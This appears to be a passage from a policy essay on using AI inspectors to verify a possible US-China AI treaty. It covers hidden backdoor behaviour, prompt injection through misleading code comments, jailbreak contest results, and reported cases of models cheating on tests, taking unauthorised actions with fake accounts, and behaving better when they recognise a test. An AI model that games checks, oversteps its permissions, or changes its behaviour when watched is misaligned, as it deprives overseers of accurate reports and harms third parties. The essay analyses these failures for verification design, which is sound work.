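The same paper proposes a solution in which the expert signs each question together with its answer. The host can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers that satisfy the rule, without revealing the questions to the monitoring party. The expert still sees the questions, and both sides must trust the expert to sign only honest answers. Chiesa and colleagues note that trusted hardware could do the signing when the answers come from an AI model, and cite Agentic Witnessing as an example. This would stop the leak of up to 80 bits, but both sides would still have to trust the AI inspector's judgement.

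### No known trial between rivals

Nobody appears to have tried any of these AI inspectors between hostile parties. Rowstron ran all three programs and used code that its owners had already published. Duddu and He attacked their own system with hostile questions, but chose both the attacks and the defences. The evaluations bot is still a proposal, and the zero-knowledge results are mathematical proofs. AI tools already review code for bugs, and AI companies screen conversations for forbidden uses, but in those cases the owner of the data wants the tool to work.

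Only the referee method has been used among people with a motive to cheat. Anchuri and colleagues point out that Arbitrum and Optimism, two services that process transactions for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, rely on it to settle disputes about calculations. Strangers with money at stake can use it to challenge a false result. But the programs in those disputes are ordinary software, and everyone involved can read the inputs.

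## Whether rivals could trust an AI inspector

Before relying on a warhead monitor, each side would want to examine its parts and know exactly what it does with a measurement and how often it will be wrong. The punched-card machine, with its simple 1970s processor and single formula, nearly meets these demands. An AI model has billions of weights, which nobody can read through like a circuit diagram, and its error rate on treaty questions is unknown.

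Shumailov and colleagues concede that their design gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, and they expect part of the gap to remain. Ordinary language is often too loose to translate into an exact mathematical function, so nobody can fully prove that the model's answers are correct.

But warhead monitors have not met the nuclear standard either, since no monitoring party has yet authenticated an information barrier. The alternative to an AI inspector may also be worse, because if a host refuses to show its code to a rival's experts, nobody from the other side will read it. A fallible inspector could be worth having if both sides know roughly how often it misses violations and how often it raises false alarms.

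### Hidden behaviour

A model's maker could train it to pass every test and still favour one side in circumstances chosen beforehand, and no current method can rule this out. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model before it starts work. Choosing a warhead monitor at random protects against a few rigged copies, but random choice does not help with an AI model because every copy has the same weights.

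A recent review suggests that outsiders are far from being able to vet a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had only Anthropic's report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

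An AI inspector's limited ability gives rivals little reason to trust it, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still answer "false" when the truth is "true".

The best reply to the worry about a rigged inspector is that a short list of permitted answers limits the damage. A rigged inspector can lie, but it cannot send out the host's code. A monitoring party that rigged it could still encode secrets in the answers, up to about 80 bits a session. That party might also want it to make false accusations, but the host could contest them by releasing the auditor's full report. A host would want the inspector to miss violations, and nobody would hear about those. Missed violations are therefore harder to correct, which is a reason not to let the host supply the only inspector.

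### Models that take shortcuts

A model can also be unreliable even if no one has sabotaged it. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and models sometimes learn to pass a check without doing the work. An inspector that learned to do this might report on a whole codebase after opening only two files.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the cheating rate at 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 per cent for Claude 4.7 Opus, based on 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks per model. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, according to CyberScoop. When users challenged them, the models admitted less than half the time that the behaviour was wrong.

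Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but does not reliably prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to. Models also switched methods, searching the web less and probing the test's own computers more.

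Newer models can do much better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of each other, but Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often, in 18.6 per cent of runs compared with 8.0 per cent for Neon.

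Even a low rate of shortcuts adds up over a long inspection. If each of 40 questions carried a 0.8 per cent risk of a shortcut, the chance of at least one would be 27 per cent. These scores are a rough guide, because they measure cheating on tasks rather than errors in judging evidence. An inspector's shortcuts may also be easier to catch. Rowstron's system records every file the auditor requests, so an ordinary program inside the enclosure could check whether the auditor had opened every file a question required.

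### Misleading files

A host writes much of what the inspector reads. It could use a comment in its code to tell the inspector to ignore errors, or describe a forbidden project as a lawful one. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text from the inspector, which has to read the files to judge them. A trick can produce a wrong answer in the current inspection, but it cannot affect later ones because the inspector keeps no memory between sessions.

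From 16 to 27 November 2026, Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their rules. They succeeded in 2.8 per cent of 5.7 million attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent against the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. If every attempt had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in about 1,000. Fooling an inspector may be easier or harder than making these models break their rules. But a host with its own copy of the inspector could practise in private and use only a trick that had worked.

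Rowstron relies on a record that the host cannot later deny. The running hash covers every file the auditor reads, so any text planted to mislead the auditor becomes part of the evidence. This deters a host only if someone else can see the evidence, and in Rowstron's design the host decides whether to release it. A treaty could give an agreed arbiter the right to open the record. It could also treat any instruction addressed to the inspector as a violation in itself, since such an instruction is much easier to recognise than the purpose of a codebase. A false description of a project would be harder to punish, because the host could say that a programmer had forgotten to update it.

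### Behaving well because it is a test

In 2026 the UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

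Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why. Training may have improved them, or they may have recognised that they were in a test. If they recognised the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in a real inspection. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

An AI inspector should be easier to test without its knowledge than a model with free access to the internet, because it always receives files and a question and returns one word. The computers in the Los Alamos warhead monitor received no signal telling them whether the object was secret, and an AI inspector's enclosure could withhold the same information. Testers would still have to make the test files look real, which is hard if they have never seen the rival's code.

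Real-world use can add to the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) based its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. An inspector's record would be harder to interpret. Years of work at compliant sites would reveal its false alarms, but a rare violation that it missed would leave its record looking clean.

### Shared errors and unequal skill

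Each side might bring its own model and compare the answers. If each model misses 10 per cent of violations and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same violation only 1 per cent of the time. If half of each model's misses come from a weakness both acquired from similar training data, and the rest are unrelated, that figure rises to about 5.3 per cent. The second model still helps, but far less than it would if all the errors were unrelated. The parties could look for shared weaknesses by giving both models the same test cases and counting those that both get wrong.

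Models can also learn to cheat from each other during an inspection. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34 per cent still cheated. The agents went on to cheat on new problems. Paired inspectors should therefore not see each other's work until both have answered.

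One side may also have better AI than the other. In Rowstron's procedure, the monitoring party's own model writes the questions, so a party with a stronger model might learn more from the same 40 answers. Weapons designers reportedly had a similar advantage when they studied the spectrum of the *Slava*'s warhead.

Both sides could reduce this advantage by using the same inspector and a fixed list of questions. The weaker side might gain more from a shared inspector, because it would read code better than any inspector that side could build alone. But the weaker side would also be less able to tell whether its rival had sabotaged the inspector. A fixed list also makes it easier for the host to prepare, and a host with better AI could use the list to disguise a violation.

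### Four remedies

Training the inspector jointly is the most direct way to address the fear of hidden behaviour. Each side could repeat the training to confirm the weights, though it would still have to search the data for sabotage. The two sides would also be limited to methods both were willing to share, which might not be the best ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. A company that withholds such evidence from the public is unlikely to give its training methods to a rival state.

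Choosing an open model, whose weights anyone can download, avoids that problem because both sides could test it for as long as they liked. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that open weights also let an attacker prepare misleading inputs in advance. Some open models also cheat a lot. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Gray Swan's results, lists those from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. Two closed models did even worse, at 50.9 and 62.8 per cent, so openness alone does not explain the results. The parties could make misleading inputs harder to prepare by approving ten open models and drawing one at random after the host had hashed its files. The host would then need inputs that misled most of the ten.

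If each side supplied one inspector, a host would have to fool or rig both models to hide a violation, and it would control only one. People would settle the disagreements. If each model wrongly flagged 2 per cent of lawful codebases, for unrelated reasons, the two would disagree about 39 times in 1,000 inspections of compliant sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest sending flagged material to a multinational committee whose computers have no outside connections. They consider such human checks critical, but admit that arranging them without leaking secrets may be hard.

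A host could also rig its model to return "compliant" every time, so every violation the other model detected would become a disagreement. The committee might then divide along national lines, as the seismologists did in 1959. Pairing the models is still better than relying on either side's alone, because it turns some violations that would have gone unnoticed into disputes.

Planted test cases address a different weakness, the lack of a known error rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI search of about 141,000 records of AI activity that found three cases of Claude breaking into real computer systems. The search had overlooked a set of relevant records, where staff later found a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that it flagged. The four known cases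 served as an unplanned test of this scan, which found all of them and no others as serious.

Four cases are too few to establish much, since a scan that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Catching 60 planted violations out of 60 would be much stronger evidence, because an inspector that missed 5 per cent of them would have only about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. That result would apply only to violations like the planted ones. A host might make its test cases too easy, so each side should supply some. The host would also have to hash and register the test cases in advance, or it could claim that any real violation was only a test.

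### Let the model search and a simple check decide

These remedies are all meant to make the model's judgement more trustworthy. A stronger option is to use the model only to search for evidence, then use a simple procedure, which both sides can repeat, to decide whether the evidence shows a violation.

Mathematics offers an example. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. Its 17 million lines were far too many for a person to check by hand, but they were written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification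 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People only had to trust the checking program and agree that the theorem it had checked was the Riemann hypothesis, without having to trust Claude or understand how it had found the argument.

Some treaty questions could be checked in the same way. Suppose a host must declare any training run of more than 10^25 operations. An AI inspector searches the logs and finds 12 runs of 10^24 operations each, with every run after the first starting from the last snapshot of the one before. A small program can compare the hashes of the snapshots and add up the operations. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold whether or not the inspector is trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, in which the model writes out an exact calculation and a cryptographic method carries it out.

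Even a mediocre searcher can be useful here, because the check discards its false alarms and a large violation may leave many traces. If a violation leaves 50 traces, a model that detects only one in ten has about a 0.5 per cent chance of missing them all, assuming its errors are independent. Scher and Thiergart make a similar argument about programs that screen a model's conversations for banned uses, since a serious violation would probably take many queries. However, a large number of traces does not help if one trick hides them all.

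Most questions about compliance cannot be settled by checking a proof in Lean, because a search that finds no violation may have missed one. Confirming that a host is complying would require a complete and genuine record of its work. Lean can't produce that record for a data centre. The record has to come from chip registers, network taps and seals, which all have gaps. The Riemann proof is also public, so anyone can repeat the check, while a treaty check would use secret files on a computer that both sides had to trust.

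Many rules also depend on purpose. A computer can confirm that a training file rewards a model for logging in with a stolen password, but it can't determine whether the host is building a weapon or testing its own defences. An inspector would have to infer the purpose from plans, messages and what the host did with the finished model.

People can disagree about such evidence even when they cooperate. When METR assessed Anthropic, it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about what it meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written. This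 was still unclear even though Anthropic had given METR extensive access.

Negotiators can make a rule easier to check by changing what it bans. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban on using a model for anything to do with cybersecurity may be easier to enforce than a ban on using it for attacks, because an inspector would only have to recognise the topic. But the broader ban would also stop both countries from using AI to find and fix flaws in their own software.

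## What the United States and China would have to settle

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed on any limit that would need a human or artificial inspector.

### What the two governments have agreed

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch when officials met in Geneva in May 2024: Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

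Talks resumed in New York in September 2026, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met as part of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published a short text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The nearly identical passages set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither passage mentions limits on AI or any way to check compliance.

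The next exchange was due in November. Bessent expected to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, was more specific. The commentary, republished by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, called for a shared definition of a major risk and for rules on which incidents a country must report, how soon, and what happens if it doesn't.

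Penalizing a country for staying silent would require a way to discover incidents it had not reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. If an agent instead escaped control inside its own developer's network, there might be no outsider to notice.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Neither government appears to have published the outcome of a separate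 November session on AI. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that session as set for that month.

The summit's main result on AI was a pledge about military use, and the public account comes from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picked its own targets during an operation a general had approved might break the first version but not the second. China does not appear to have published a matching text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

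Checking the pledge would be harder than counting chips. Any record of who approved a strike would be inside a military command system, which a state is very unlikely to open to its rival. A software update could also remove the approval step soon after inspectors left.

### What proof gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why rivals so rarely accept inspection, even when both might gain from a limit. As *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises their argument, a state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge compliance, but the same access can expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and other national technical means are not enough, and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side.

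Some technologies make this easier than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI falls between the two. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company one day and an intelligence agency the next. According to Daley, a monitor checking that a training run was below a threshold might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

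Hashes hide the contents of records but not their number or timing. Regular reports could show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and gaps could show how often its machines fail. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, these clues might reveal when its next model is due. The host also has to consider what a rival could learn from the same data in five years, with better AI.

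### Why better monitors might make agreement harder

Daley argues that in AI these problems make each other worse. A host that fears spying releases less data, which leaves the monitoring party less certain. The agreement's opponents in that country use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the host's fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it can find more in every disclosure, including secrets unrelated to compliance.

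Better AI could make a deal harder to reach. Suppose, as an invented example, that the monitoring party needs detailed records of 30 per cent of a data centre's work to be confident of catching a violation, and the host will release up to 40 per cent. A deal is possible. Better AI then lets the monitoring party reach the same confidence with 20 per cent, but also lets it infer so much from the records that the host will release only 15 per cent. A deal is no longer possible because the host will release less than the monitoring party needs.

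With different numbers, better AI would have made the deal easier. Daley does not estimate how fast either effect grows, and so identifies a danger without showing that it will prevail. The outcome depends largely on whether engineers can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, a property Daley calls filterability. An information barrier that reports only "yes" or "no" has much more of it than a live feed of a cluster's power use. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown the same for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. Such a system also cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

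### Who decides how much checking is enough

The demand for stricter checks can never be fully satisfied, because every monitor misses something. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, argues that what counts as "adequate" verification is therefore a political choice. Detection limits and measurable error rates narrow the reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Daley gives the example of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number was derived from seismic data.

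Opponents of a limit on AI training could keep describing new ways to cheat and treat each as proof that the agreement was unverifiable. Some of these objections would be right. Daley suggests sorting them in advance. The two sides would agree which kinds of cheating to test, disclose who funds the tests, have independent teams repeat them, and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trusted could keep the most sensitive methods secret so that the results did not show others how to evade the agreement. The two sides would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it would be harder to reopen a technical question whenever they came close to agreement.

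### A proposal from researchers in both countries

Twelve researchers, including Americans and Chinese, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. They draw lessons from past cooperation, then examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. For example, someone could check that "every training run above 10^25 operations is on the register," but "Keep AI under human control" is too broad to check.

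Verification can rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and most existing designs for AI fit roughly under one of these headings. Inspections and staff interviews are forms of oversight, zero-knowledge proofs are a form of proof, and network taps and security features in chips are infrastructure. Using several approaches together makes sense because they fail in different ways. For example, a proof can show that a declared calculation followed the rules, but finding an undeclared computing cluster takes people or sensors.

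Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop such methods in a way both would trust. The paper commits neither government to anything. Its value is more like that of the work the Group of Scientific Experts did before the test-ban talks. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks there will not be that much time with AI.

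### Terms an agreement would need

Daley's test case is an agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of compute unless the developer declares them in advance and accepts monitoring. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would receive narrow reports, compare them with lists of chips and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. The two governments would still have to agree on several terms that engineers cannot decide for them.

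The United States and China would first have to decide how large a violation the system must catch, and how fast. Speed matters because a developer can secretly copy a finished model, which makes it harder to destroy than an illegal missile. Daley writes that detection once the model is finished provides "information, not a warning". A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips takes about four weeks to do 10^25 operations. If a monitor has the same independent chance of noticing the run each week, that chance must be 44 per cent to give a 90 per cent chance of detection before the run ends. A 90 per cent chance of detection by the halfway point, which would leave two weeks to respond, requires a weekly chance of 68 per cent. With 100,000 chips the run takes only three days, so a weekly check might come too late, and the agreement would need faster monitoring for larger clusters.

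The two countries would also have to settle who keeps the raw data. If the host keeps the records and sends only hashes, it reveals little, but it can refuse to produce the records in a dispute, as Iran did with its camera recordings. If a joint secretariat holds them, a leak or a spy could expose every laboratory at once. A compromise would be to store them in the host country under both sides' seals and delete them on an agreed date. Keeping them longer would help to resolve late accusations but would also give future AI more to analyse. Private companies own most of this data, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that these companies have no part in the proposed incident channel.

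A joint American and Chinese committee would split evenly whenever one government accused the other, so it could not settle accusations by majority vote, as the test-ban treaty's council can when deciding whether to send inspectors. The two governments could let a secretariat report that a record had failed an agreed test, and each could decide for itself whether the failure was a violation. Their treaty would then have to specify what one government may do if the other disagrees, such as suspending its own declarations. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would probably have to join, and they could supply neutral members for a panel.

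The hardest term to settle may be what happens after an ambiguous alarm. Daley calls for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, from closer inspection to suspending access to each other's markets. The parties would also have to decide whether a suspected run may continue during the dispute. If it may, a cheating party can finish the model before the dispute is resolved. Pausing the run prevents this, but one three-day pause a month for false alarms would take away a tenth of an honest host's computing time. The parties could instead let the run continue but keep the model under seal until they resolve the alarm.

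Either government could use the incident channel to ask for an explanation before making a public accusation. But such channels work only if someone answers. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. A deadline would help. For instance, if no reply came within a day, the next step would follow automatically.

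### Whether the leading side would agree

All this assumes that both sides want an agreement, but the country with the better AI may not. Daley concedes that if a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, warning the rival can only weaken that advantage. The leader would then have no reason to accept monitoring, even though the side that is behind would welcome it.

American officials have often talked about the need to stay ahead of China. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace and for cooperation with China, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

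China has its own reasons to hesitate, even though it is slightly behind. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. A complete register of China's chips would show Washington where those restrictions were failing and how well Chinese factories were doing. Beijing might reasonably suspect that a monitor built to verify a treaty would also help enforce the export controls.

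The argument for accepting some monitoring anyway is that surprise is dangerous. A government that suddenly discovers its rival is far ahead might rush out unsafe systems or do something worse. Daley argues that both sides gain from warning of each other's progress if each expects the other to keep developing AI, neither expects a small lead to last, and an emergency race would hurt them more than secrecy would help. Providing warning also restricts them less than a cap does, because both can keep building.

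The two countries also share an interest in managing accidents. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might break into a Chinese bank. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the centre, told Lim and Kok that the countries need only acknowledge that both are vulnerable to have an alert system, even if they do not trust each other.

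The leader may also need monitoring for its own purposes. If American laboratories wanted to slow down to make a model safer, they would want evidence that Chinese laboratories were not using the time to overtake them. This argument grows stronger as the lead shrinks, but it fails if Washington believes it is about to win permanently.

The case for warning is therefore much stronger for incidents than for training runs, because reporting an accident embarrasses a leader somewhat, while declaring a training run may give away its plans. A leader would give away least by declaring a run in a data centre so large that the rival's satellites had already found it.
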